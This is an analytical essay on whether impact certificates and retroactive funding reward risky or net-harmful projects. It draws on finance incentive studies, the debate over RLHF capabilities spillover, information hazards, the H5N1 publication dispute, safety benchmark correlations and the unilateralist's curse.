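It is hard to measure the effect of stock options on risk-taking because risky companies may grant more of them. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, avoided this problem by studying companies that set pay in plans lasting several years. These plans partly determine when a big increase in options arrives, regardless of what is happening at the company that year. A 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. At a company whose volatility was 30%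 a year, that would mean a rise to about 31%. NBER's *Option Grants and CEO Risk-Taking* (2017) reports that executives raised volatility mainly by increasing the company's borrowing.

Chicago Booth's *Should you give your CEO stock options?* describes the extra risk that executives take when given options as moderate and possibly useful, since they may otherwise be too cautious. A chief executive has a career and often much personal wealth tied up in one company. An investor with small stakes in fifty impact certificates has less reason to be cautious and might respond more strongly. However, volatility is not the same as harm, and shareholders may welcome it.

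An experiment with bank loan officers is closer to the choice a certificate investor faces. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013) had professional lenders in an emerging market assess small-business loans under different pay schemes. A 2011 draft describes three types. The first rewarded officers for making loans, the second rewarded them only if the loans performed, and the third also penalised them for defaults. Retroactive funding resembles the second type.

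Officers who faced strong rewards and penalties examined applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions. The improvement was smaller when the pay came later or when the officers were protected from losses. Their response to money did not depend on how risk-averse, optimistic or overconfident they were, so a market that screened out reckless people might gain less than its designers hoped.

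The scheme also changed how risky the officers believed the loans to be. Officers with permissive incentives rated loans as significantly less risky than officers paid for performance rated the same loans, even though many had years of experience. This supports Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's worry that the prospect of profit would bias well-meaning people. Investors may sincerely underestimate the chance of a disaster even if they would never knowingly fund one.

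### Bonuses that arrive late or go back

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators in Britain and the European Union made banks delay part of their bonuses and, in some cases, recover them if things later went wrong. This is the closest finance has come to a large trial of delayed rewards, and the results are unclear.

Kleymenova and Tuna (2021) found that Britain's 2010 pay code reduced banks' contribution to risk in the financial system, according to *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules*, a Bank of England paper by Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022). But Vijay Yerramilli (2025), in slides for a conference on bank research, warns that other changes at the time make the code's effect hard to isolate. Sakalauskaite and Harris still considered the evidence on pay and behaviour limited ten years after the rules came in. Their own data, which Fortune (2022) reports came from six major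 banks, suggest that longer pay delays increased bankers' total pay. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) finds no empirical evidence that pay restrictions are either necessary or sufficient to curb bank risk.

Theoretical results on delaying bonuses are also mixed. According to *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, a moderate delay reliably makes managers more careful only if they have good enough alternatives elsewhere, and a very long compulsory delay backfires. Britain, meanwhile, has replaced an eight-year rule dating from 2015, described in Board Agenda's *Rule change means earlier bonuses for bankers* (2025), with a single four-year minimum, in force since October 2025 and described in A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform*. A trader with a 5% chance of disaster each year has an 81% chance of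 avoiding one for four years and a 66% chance of avoiding one for eight.

A retroactive funder could wait much longer than a bank before paying, but investors will charge for the delay. If they want a return of 10% a year, a ten-year wait multiplies the payment they need by 2.6. The funder would have to offer this larger payment for harmless projects too, unless it could tell in advance which projects needed the wait.

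### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

None of these studies measured harm to outsiders. Shue and Townsend measured share prices, and Cole and colleagues measured the quality of a bank's loans. The studies give good reason to think that people take more risk when their pay rewards it, and that they may do so without noticing. They don't show how much damage an impact market would do. Some features of finance probably exaggerate the problem, since traders can create risk within hours and few of them took the job to help others.

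However, the most important difference is that financial losses show up in accounts, while many social harms don't. When Oz's fund crashes, the loss appears in dollars within the year, and everyone knows whose fund it was. A bank also eventually finds out which borrowers failed to repay. Social harms may be spread thinly over millions of people, take decades to appear, or have so many causes that nobody can say which project was responsible.

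So far we have assumed that a project that turns out badly earns nothing. That is true only if the funder knows it turned out badly. Suppose a project produces $5 million of visible benefits and $8 million of harm that nobody has traced to it. Its ex post value is −$3 million, but a funder who counts only what it can see will pay $5 million for the certificate, so the investor is rewarded even though the project did more harm than good.

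## Harms that an AI safety funder may not see when it pays

Suppose the funder in the last example subtracts whatever harm it can find. If it finds half of the $8 million of harm, it pays $1 million instead of $5 million, even though the project did more harm than good. It pays nothing only if it finds at least five-eighths of the harm.

*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* lists some ways an AI safety project can accidentally do harm. It can draw attention to dangerous information, run a publicity campaign that backfires, carry out a risky experiment, speed up the arrival of powerful AI or intensify the competition between AI companies. Funders could easily miss these harms, because few of them would appear in a report on what the project achieved.

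| Why the harm is out of sight | What the funder sees | What the funder misses |
|---|---|---|
| It comes late | A useful new training method | Dangerous systems that arrive sooner, years after the payment |
| It falls on many people | A popular tool | Slightly less time for everyone to prepare |
| It has several causes | A safety paper and, separately, a commercial boom | The paper's share in causing the boom |
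| Luck or a last-minute catch prevented it | Successful experiments | The accident that nearly happened |
| Nobody can discuss it without spreading it | An impressive finding | How someone could misuse the finding |

A near miss does no damage, so a funder who pays by results ignores it, even though it may be the best available evidence of how dangerous the work was. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that leading US government laboratories reported several safety lapses in 2014. In one, a deadly strain of bird flu had contaminated cultures of a milder strain. Anyone who judged those laboratories by their published research would not have known about it. A team that hopes to sell a certificate also has a financial reason not to disclose its near misses.

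A reviewer who thinks a paper could help someone build a weapon can't publish the reasons without also helping that person. If the funder refuses to pay and won't explain why, the researchers can't respond to the objection and investors don't learn what to avoid.

### A safety method that helped to sell chatbots

Capabilities spillover happens when safety work also makes AI systems more powerful or brings powerful systems sooner. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People choose which of a language model's answers they prefer, and developers use these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people will like. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This can make a chatbot more helpful and less offensive without anyone having to define good behaviour exactly, but it also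 gives the developer a better product.

Paul Christiano, who had proposed certificates of impact in 2014, worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He expected the simple version of RLHF to fail eventually, because people can't reliably judge actions whose consequences they don't understand. He was mainly interested in more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. But most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements at all, so he set out to show that the simple version worked.

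Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, argued that the research had been worthwhile because researchers can study the harder problems more productively after solving the basic ones, and because many later safety proposals use the same technical ingredients. He thought it had little effect on the pace of AI, since developers could get similar results by training models to imitate good answers and would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. These guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

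Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, thought the effect was much larger. He estimated that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, open to everyone and built on a model whose abilities the public had not yet noticed.

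The two disagreed less once they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept. But Christiano guessed that powerful AI would have arrived 1–4 weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks because he expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his estimate implies that RLHF alone sped up powerful AI by at least 4–8 weeks.

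Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon provided a comparison. One commenter believed it had not gone through RLHF, and it behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained it poorly, noting that it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. The example gives Habryka some support, but it doesn't show whether the bad behavior came from a lack of RLHF or from careless training.

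Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm, because they wouldn't have. Christiano answered in the same discussion that doing something sooner matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. That seems right, and it implies that a funder should pay for the value to safety researchers of having RLHF early, minus the harm to everyone from AI arriving early. Christiano conceded a weakness in the case for the benefits. He had expected the more ambitious methods to start working on fairly small models, but they needed models about 100 times larger, so safety researchers could have worked on other things while they waited for someone else to develop RLHF.

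Suppose a funder values RLHF's safety benefit at $50 million and the harm from each lost week at $20 million. If RLHF lost four days, the harm is about $11 million and the net benefit is about $39 million. If it lost four weeks, the harm is $80 million, which exceeds the benefit by $30 million. Christiano's figure of a few days and Habryka's figure of weeks don't measure exactly the same thing, but they differ enough that the funder could pay a large reward under one and nothing under the other.

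A funder paying in 2020 would have seen a successful first experiment, a language-model project completed in 2019 and a follow-up that looked ready for use in products. There was no commercial boom yet, so the funder would probably have paid for the full benefit. By February 2023, when the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months, the funder would have known there was a possible harm to weigh. In 2026 it would have three more years of history, but it would still have to guess what would have happened without RLHF, because all of that history comes from a world in which RLHF existed. Hindsight would also make ChatGPT's success look more predictable than it was.

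Even after waiting, a funder can't be sure how much harm a project did by bringing advanced AI a week closer. Christiano argued that losing a week was not a major harm, because few people were working to reduce AI risk in 2018. This is a good argument if safety work grows in step with AI progress, because the week lost is then an early one, when little safety work was being done. If safety work grows with the calendar instead, the lost week comes at the end, when many more people are working on the problem.

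### Findings that could help the wrong people

A project can also do harm by publishing something true. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Among the kinds he distinguished, a data hazard comes from dangerous details, such as a bomb blueprint. An idea hazard needs no details, since learning that something is possible may be enough for a capable developer. An attention hazard comes from pointing out a danger that is already public, which saves an enemy from having to search for it. Bostrom called progress in a field a "development hazard" when it gives people new powers with bad consequences, even if no particular enemy is waiting to use them.

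Some of these hazards are much easier for a funder to spot than others. A reviewer can check a paper for dangerous data, but it is harder to tell whether an idea will inspire someone to do harm, and a warning about a danger may look entirely beneficial. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of US concern about bioterrorism, which prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons programme. A retroactive funder might well have rewarded the reports that raised the alarm.

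In AI safety, much of the argument has been about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. Researchers hope to use it to detect deception, but people who understand a system better can usually improve it too. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) suggest that a finding could directly lead to a better design or inspire someone else's research, and that interpretability tools could help developers test changes faster. Hobbhahn and Chan think the risk grows as the work becomes more useful, so the field may have been harmless so far only because its tools are still weak.

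They also expect a few findings to have most of the impact, good or bad. A researcher who has safely published five minor results has therefore learned little about whether publishing a major one is safe.

*Interpretability externalities case study*, a forum post from September 2023, examines one possible case of spillover. The designers of H3, an alternative to the usual language-model architecture, wrote that an interpretability paper by the AI company Anthropic had inspired them. In the usual architecture, the computing needed to process a text grows with the square of its length, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 words takes 100 times as much. With H3, it would take only about 13 times as much.

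Chan commented on the post that, as far as he knew, no such advance had led to lasting improvements in the best models. He cautioned that each case is weak evidence, because so few advances of any kind last. Another commenter replied that interpretability had led to just as few improvements in alignment, and that far more papers used it to improve capabilities. Christopher Potts of Stanford takes a broader view of interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, and credits the study of attention, the mechanism by which language models relate words to one another, with many fundamental improvements. Potts counts this in the field's favour, but a safety funder might have to count some of it as harm.

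H3's use of interpretability research is known because its designers named their source. A company that used an interpretability finding in a secret model would have no reason to tell anyone, so the funder would see only a well-regarded safety paper.

### The dispute over transmissible bird flu

Biologists had a similar argument a decade earlier, with higher stakes. The H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams submitted papers describing how they had made it transmissible between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. US officials asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel with no power to stop publication.

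In December 2011 the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board's main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk of misuse. In March 2012 it reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing both in full, unanimously for one paper and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. A funder who relied on the board's advice would have refused to pay for either paper in December but paid for both in March.

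Leaving out the details would have dealt only with the data hazard. One of the scientists had already described the work at a conference in September 2011, so other people knew it was possible. The dispute then drew worldwide attention. Lewis and colleagues point out that a public row about whether to release something also advertises it and shows would-be attackers what experts fear most.

Supporters of publication argued that health officials needed to know which changes in wild viruses to watch for. Opponents thought the papers would make it easier for someone to create a dangerous strain, and that the scientists should never have done the work. Six years later, Lewis and colleagues considered the arguments largely unresolved. A retroactive funder could have waited that long and still not known whether it was paying for better surveillance or for harm that had not happened yet.

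The US government has since moved its main decision to before the research begins. A policy from July 2026 bans federal funding for the most dangerous experiments of this type. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) adds that projects that may make biological agents more harmful will face independent assessment. The policy also aims to safeguard knowledge gained from high-risk experiments, though ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that it should not impede the publication of basic or applied research. The ban applies to federal money, and Epstein notes that the 2024 policy it replaced did not cover privately funded research. Private retroactive funders would therefore have to set their own rules, and without such rules they would not consider the danger until the results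 existed.

### What withholding results costs

Secrecy can also make people less safe. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They left its genetic sequence out of a public database to prevent misuse, which also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their tests contradicted the findings about how different the toxin was and whether antitoxins worked. Lewis and colleagues see this as a sign that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. If the sequence had been public, other scientists might have found the error sooner.

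AI safety researchers would lose similar checks if they stopped publishing. Hobbhahn and Chan argue that solving alignment probably requires many people to build on one another's work, which newcomers can't do if results circulate only among friends. Publication also brings criticism, and people take more care over work that strangers will read. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose opinion they include, thinks that serious barriers to sharing would be toxic to a young field. He would rather avoid projects that are too dangerous to publish than do them in secret, and he considers most worries about indirect effects too speculative to act on.

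Another researcher in the same collection thinks that understanding models well enough to detect deception would probably also make much more powerful systems possible, and wants organisations to agree on ways of sharing secrets before they need them. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest a compromise in which researchers first show risky findings to a small trusted group and publish low-risk ones widely. This seems sensible for a paper that clearly describes a more efficient design, but it helps less with an idea that nobody has yet thought of using to build better models.

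Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of knowledge are so large that society may still invest too little in it. He also warned that rules restricting information have often served special interests. Critics of the 2026 biology policy also worry about lost knowledge. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious disease experts fear the policy will weaken preparations for future outbreaks.

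A retroactive funder is badly placed to weigh the harms of publishing risky research against the harms of withholding it. If it penalizes risky publications, it will not see the treatments and corrections that are lost as a result. If it pays only for visible results, a researcher who rightly keeps a dangerous finding secret earns nothing. Companies face the same problem when they slow down for safety. According to *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Anthropic has told investors that it delayed some releases and limited early access to some models so that its safety measures could keep up. These decisions may have prevented harm, but they did not produce a successful project that a funder could reward.

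### Attempts to measure the spillover

A funder might hope to replace these arguments with a measurement. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything other than general ability. They gave 26 chat models a capabilities score, using a dozen ordinary tests of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. The score is the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most, and it accounts for about 71% of the variation in their results. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

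A correlation of 100% means identical rankings, and a negative one means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test. Ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety test with a similar correlation is hardly distinct from them. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
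|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people are likely to prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

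The choice of test can matter more than the topic. Ren and colleagues compared two tests of how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Scores on one test had a correlation of 20.1% with the model's accuracy, while scores on the other had a correlation of 95.5%.

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied largely tracked models' general ability. A funder who paid for higher scores on one of these, TruthfulQA, would mostly reward people for training bigger models. Ren and colleagues called it "safetywashing" to present such progress as safety, and warned that researchers have a reason to do it when they apply for grants. A large retroactive reward would give them a stronger reason.

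These correlations can help a funder avoid paying for ordinary AI progress under another name, but they don't measure the harm a project does. The figure for MT-Bench shows that more capable models give more pleasing answers, but it doesn't show how much RLHF sped up the arrival of powerful AI. A low correlation doesn't show that a project is harmless either, because someone could still use its findings to build a better model. Ren and colleagues also left out research on transparency, which includes interpretability, because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their results describe models from 2024 and earlier, and by then some tests had already stopped measuring something distinct from general capability.

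Measuring how much effort goes into safety is difficult too. In 2026 Anthropic estimated, from approximate labels for a single week, that about 6% of its research computing went to safety. If that computing advanced capabilities at the same rate as the rest, safety work would account for about 6% of the progress that comes from research computing. This fits Christiano's view that spillover is normally a small part of the total. But one idea as useful as RLHF could advance capabilities far more than its share of computing suggests. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also points out that labs do not yet keep the records an audit would need, and that safety work can advance capabilities even when an inspector has correctly recorded all the computing.

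A funder could ask for a more direct test, in which a team applies its method to a fixed model and reports how the model's general abilities change. This would show whether a safety technique also makes the model better at mathematics, but it would miss effects such as a rival company reading the paper and building something new, or a product launch bringing in billions of dollars. Funders would have to judge those effects themselves, and they may disagree as widely as Christiano and Habryka did. If they disagree, the owner of a certificate needs only one of them to think that the harm was small.

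## When the most optimistic buyer sets the price

Suppose 20 funders evaluate a finished project. Nineteen decide that it did more harm than good and refuse to buy its certificate. The twentieth thinks it did $5 million worth of good and pays $5 million. The owner earns as much as if all 20 had agreed with the twentieth, because a certificate needs only one buyer. By refusing to buy, the other 19 keep their own money out of the project but don't lower the certificate's price.

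*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* therefore argues that a certificate's price follows the most that any future funder will be willing to pay. If *W*₁, …, *W*ₙ are the amounts that *n* possible funders will offer, then an investor, ignoring interest, expects to receive

E[max(*W*₁, …, *W*ₙ)].

Another funder can raise the highest offer but can't lower it, even by offering nothing. This problem comes from disagreement about a project, unlike the distribution mismatch, which exists even when everyone agrees. It would remain even if every funder subtracted all the harm it believed the project had done.

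The formula slightly overstates the price, because an enthusiastic buyer with no rivals could bargain it down. But retroactive funders have promised to pay for the good they see, and a funder who bargained hard would give investors less reason to back the next project.

Share prices can behave in the same way. *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets* (Scheinkman and Xiong, 2004) explains Miller's 1977 argument. Investors who think a share is overpriced can normally sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and hoping to buy it back for less. If they can't, they can only stay out of the market, and the price reflects the optimists' views. Short selling would help less with impact certificates, because critics who bet against a harmful project still lose money if some funder is likely to buy its certificates.

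### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, put numbers on the unilateralist's curse. If a step is in fact harmful and each of *N* well-meaning people has a probability *p* of thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ,

provided that their errors are independent. This chance rises towards certainty as *N* grows. This is true even if nobody's estimates are biased. A group's average estimate tends to become more accurate as the group grows, but its highest estimate drifts further above the truth.

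One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits and hadn't, but it took only one person to make the mistake for everyone. The example is imperfect, since Austin mainly wanted some hunting and a touch of home.

Now suppose 20 funders each have an independent 5% chance of misjudging a harmful project as good. The chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one gets it wrong. With 100 funders, that chance is over 99%.

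These figures assume independent errors, but funders in a small field read the same forums and consult the same experts, so they will often be right or wrong together. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels whose members are all influenced by a common factor. When 14 independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, at least two take each side on about 95% of questions. With a correlation of 0.5, that share falls to 63%, but the chance that all 14 are wrong rises from about 1 in 20 million to 1.5%.

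The same kind of model gives these results for the 20 funders:

| Correlation between funders | Chance that at least one misjudges the project | Average number who do, when anyone does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 2.9 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

On average, one funder in 20 makes the mistake, however correlated their judgments are. Funders who think alike make mistakes on fewer projects, but when they do, more money is available for the certificate and fewer people object.

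An impact market makes the curse worse, because investors can act on the mere chance of a mistake. Suppose the harmful project costs $1 million and any funder who misjudges it will pay $5 million for the certificate. If the 20 funders made grants and erred independently, they would fund 64% of such projects. In an impact market, investors who expect a 64% chance of a sale expect to receive $3.2 million, so they will fund all of them. Investors need only a 20% chance of a sale to break even, and five independent funders would be enough to provide it. With 20 funders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the chance is still 34%. Investors would stay away only if the funders nearly always agreed.

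Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share their information, hold a majority vote, or demand stronger evidence before acting alone. In one version of their model, a person deciding alone should go ahead whenever the estimated value is above zero, which happens half the time. If four people could each act, each should act only on a much higher estimate, which would occur about 24% of the time. A retroactive funder could apply the same rule by treating other funders' refusals as evidence against a certificate. But the price would fall only if the least cautious funders did this too.

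Deferring to the majority also has a drawback. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that mavericks have often brought about progress that most of their contemporaries opposed. If each of 20 funders had only a 5% chance of recognising an excellent project, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did, and investors could finance the project on that basis. Supporters of impact markets want this to happen. It works well in fields where a mistaken purchase wastes some money, but badly where the mistake could be a catastrophe.

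### A billion-dollar buyer who may never appear

In Ofer's OpenAI example, a 10% chance of a $1 billion payment supports a price of about $100 million. The 10% can combine luck with disagreement. Perhaps there is a 50% chance that the company will look like a success and, if it does, a 20% chance that a very rich funder will decide it was worth the risk:

0.5 × 0.2 × $1 billion = $100 million.

One participant in the discussion proposed publishing a warning early on, asking funders not to buy OpenAI's certificates even if OpenAI succeeded. But the price would stay the same if the warning persuaded every funder except the one investors were counting on.

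By Ofer's rough test in *being an individual alignment grantmaker*, a harmful project's price falls to a tenth of what it would otherwise be only if investors see less than a 10% chance that any relevant funder will approve of it. With 20 independent funders, each could wrongly approve such a project only about 0.5% of the time. With 100, the limit is about 0.1%. Few funders could honestly promise such accuracy about AI safety projects, where informed people disagree about whether whole organisations have done more good than harm.

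### Resale and new funders

If buyers can resell certificates, the price can rise above what even the most optimistic of them thinks a project is worth. Suppose two groups of investors each value a certificate at $5 million. A study next month will favour one of two theories, and each outcome is equally likely. The first group will value the certificate at $8 million if the study favours theory A and $2 million if it favours theory B, while the second group will do the reverse. Whatever the result, somebody will then pay $8 million. If we ignore interest, competing investors in both groups will therefore pay up to $8 million now, although none thinks the project is worth more than $5 million.

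*Understanding Speculative Bubbles* (Werner, 2026) calls a price like this a speculative bubble and describes a case from China. Eighteen companies issued put warrants, which would pay off only if share prices fell far enough. The stock market then boomed, making the warrants practically worthless, but people kept trading them at high prices while the rules prohibited short selling. Speculators in such a market mostly take money from one another. The first sale of an impact certificate, though, funds the work, so investors who expect to resell at a profit can put more money into a harmful project.

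Resale also weakens a funder's reason to judge carefully. A foundation that keeps a certificate has spent its money on the good it believes the project did. If it can sell the certificate to another foundation, it may buy one it has doubts about. Drescher's impact market team said it was prepared to limit the number of resales, cap the value of certificates and retire the ones it bought. A cap seems especially useful because it limits what the most optimistic buyer can pay. With a cap of $5 million, a 10% chance of a sale is worth at most $500,000, however rich the future funders are.

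Ofer and Cotton-Barratt argue that choosing the first funders carefully may not help much if anyone can join later, since investors will think about who might be buying in five or ten years. They are especially worried about markets that sell certificates for recruiting new funders, because people could then profit from bringing in careless ones. Linch (2023), who worked with a grant-making fund, warns in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* that a new grant-maker often can't tell whether others rejected a project for good reasons, rejected it for bad ones or never looked at it.

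This conflicts with Astral Codex Ten's hope for many large funders. Adding funders makes the market more dependable for good projects, but it also increases the chance that at least one funder will misjudge a bad project.

Drescher's team replied that nobody can prevent open entry, because anyone with money and a large Twitter following can already offer rewards. They compared their market to a bazaar whose owner worries about stolen goods. If security is strict enough, thieves will trade elsewhere and the bazaar won't increase theft. Ofer answered that there was no other large source of retroactive funding for work on existential risks, so most people the market attracted would have had nowhere else to go. A successful market might also inspire less careful competitors. Ofer's reply seems right about a large market, though it suggests that a small one with a fixed list of funders would do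 little damage.

Drescher also proposed a "pot", a fund that experts would spend on good projects and that would grow with the market. It was meant to keep careful buyers influential even if many careless ones joined. The pot could draw investors and founders towards better projects, which matters when both are scarce, but it would not lower the price a careless funder was willing to pay for a bad project.

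### Would anyone invest for an unknown buyer?

Drescher doubts that investors would put more than tiny sums into a project just in the hope that an unknown funder might one day like it. Similarly, people who buy internet domain names hoping to resell a few do so only while the names are very cheap. An investor might wait five or 20 years for a funder who may never appear or may not want that particular certificate. Drescher assumes that the investor could meanwhile earn a safe 10–30% a year elsewhere.

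Waiting does make a large difference to Ofer's example. These are the most an investor would pay for a 10% chance of $1 billion:

| Return available elsewhere | Payment after 5 years | Payment after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | $62 million | $15 million |
| 30% a year | $27 million | $0.5 million |

If the chance of a sale were 0.1% instead of 10%, every figure would be 100 times smaller. But few people can safely earn even 10% a year, so most of these prices are probably too low.

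Ofer answered that the buyer could be a well-meaning funder rather than a reckless one. Out of 100 such well-meaning funders, some might sincerely judge that OpenAI, Anthropic or EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that works on emerging diseases, had been worth backing from the start. Investors would only need to expect an ordinary funder to misjudge a famous organisation.

Drescher replied that it then becomes hard to see what difference impact markets would make, because altruistic funders already give large sums to organisations like these, and no market can reliably prevent mistakes that the best grant-makers also make. That is a fair point about organisations that can already raise money. Drescher's doubts about investors are also persuasive for an obscure project with no obvious buyer. The danger comes from projects between these cases, which nobody will pay for now but which a known,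 rich funder might plausibly admire later.

### Who pays the people who build the market?

The builders of an impact market decide whether to launch it, whom to invite as funders, which certificates to delete and whether to keep the power to shut it down. If they can later sell a certificate for creating the market, they too would be rewarded for benefits without being penalized for harm. They would also have a reason to admit more funders and keep the rules simple, because a bigger market would make their certificate more valuable.

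Ofer and Cotton-Barratt therefore want donors to pay for such work only in advance. They ask retroactive funders to promise not to buy the credit for it, at least for work done before someone has solved the problem of rewarding harmful projects. They also want effective altruists to disapprove of anyone who tries to sell that credit, and to reach at least a weak consensus before anyone launches a market, so that the most optimistic builder doesn't decide for everybody.

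Drescher's team had already launched a small market when this proposal appeared. They said they wanted to pay the rent, not get rich, and Drescher had left a well-paid software job to do the work. They promised never to enter their own certificates in a contest they were judging, and were open to staying out of other contests too. But they resisted a complete ban because they were already offering rewards for solutions to the market's problems.

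The team could have kept those rewards by announcing a fixed fee for each safety problem, with no share in the market's later success. With advance funding, the builders would no longer stand to make a fortune from taking a risk with the project, though they still would not be neutral, since people whose salaries depend on a project seldom recommend abandoning it. Even if funders promised not to buy the credit, a single rich funder who ignored the promise could restore the incentive. Social disapproval might work better, since it would fall on the builders who tried to sell.

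## Judging projects by what could be expected at the start

A funder that wants to stop rewarding lucky gambles can ask how a project looked before anyone knew the result. If sensible people would have expected it to do more harm than good, the funder pays nothing, however well it turned out. Drescher built this idea into a rule for impact markets, the Impact Attribution Norm, formerly called Attributed Impact. Ofer and Cotton-Barratt doubt that funders would apply it reliably, and psychology experiments give that doubt some support.

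### The lower of two values

Under this norm, funders value a project at the lower of its expected value at the start (ex ante) and the value it turned out to have (ex post). A project therefore earns money only if it was worth doing on the evidence available at the start and turned out well.

Drescher gives the example of a doctor whose treatment for a mild headache has a 99% chance of being fatal. Even if the patient survives and the headache goes away, under the norm the treatment is worth no more than it was when the doctor prescribed it, which is far less than zero. The same goes for someone who starts many dangerous projects and tries to sell only the few that worked. Projects that risk extinction also fail the test, because the chance of killing everyone counts against them even though no investor would be left to lose money.

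Under the ex post half of the rule, the funder does not pay for failures, whereas a grant-maker does. Drescher compares the rule to the traditional definition of knowledge in philosophy, under which a belief has to be both justified and true. Someone can still satisfy the rule by luck. Drescher imagines an altruist who reads more than 450 studies linking a gene to depression and sets up a school screening programme that tells children with the gene how to get therapy. The link turns out to be false, but many of the children were depressed anyway and got help sooner. The altruist gets paid, and Drescher sees no harm in that.

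The definition also requires the seller of a certificate to argue that the project looked good in advance, while the funder looks for weaknesses in the argument. It should be reasonable for a typical market participant to accept this argument, and the argument has to count the effects on everyone, including animals and people outside the market. The seller must also compare the project with an ordinary course of events. Otherwise someone could attack a computer network every week, skip a week, and ask for a reward for not attacking.

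The condition about typical participants fits badly with the main argument for impact markets, which is that some investors know more than everyone else. Suppose a project costs $1 million and brings $5 million in benefits if it works. Most people give it a one in ten chance of working, so they put its ex ante value at $500,000. An investor with special knowledge correctly gives it an even chance, which makes its ex ante value $2.5 million. If the funder goes by the typical view, it will pay at most $500,000, which is less than the project costs, so the investor won't fund it. The investor could avoid this problem by buying the certificate and then publishing the evidence before work begins, but that works only if the evidence is easy to share.

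### Three ways to turn the test into a payment

A funder could use the ex ante value in at least three ways that give investors very different incentives. In the earlier example, the choice is between a project that is certain to produce $2 million of value and one with an even chance of +$10 million or −$8 million. The gamble's ex ante value is $1 million, so the safe project is better.

Under the first rule, the funder pays a project's full ex post value if its ex ante value was positive. Both projects pass this test, so the gamble has an expected reward of 0.5 × $10 million = $5 million, the same as without the test. The rule excludes projects that were bad from the start, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to choose riskier projects among those that pass.

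The second is a cap, which is how the norm works if the funder pays the lower value. A successful gamble now earns its ex ante value of $1 million and a failed one earns nothing, so the expected reward is $500,000. The safe project still earns $2 million, so investors prefer it. But the funder now pays, on average, only half of what the gamble is worth. If the gamble costs $500,000, as we assumed earlier, the investor only breaks even on a project that is worth doing.

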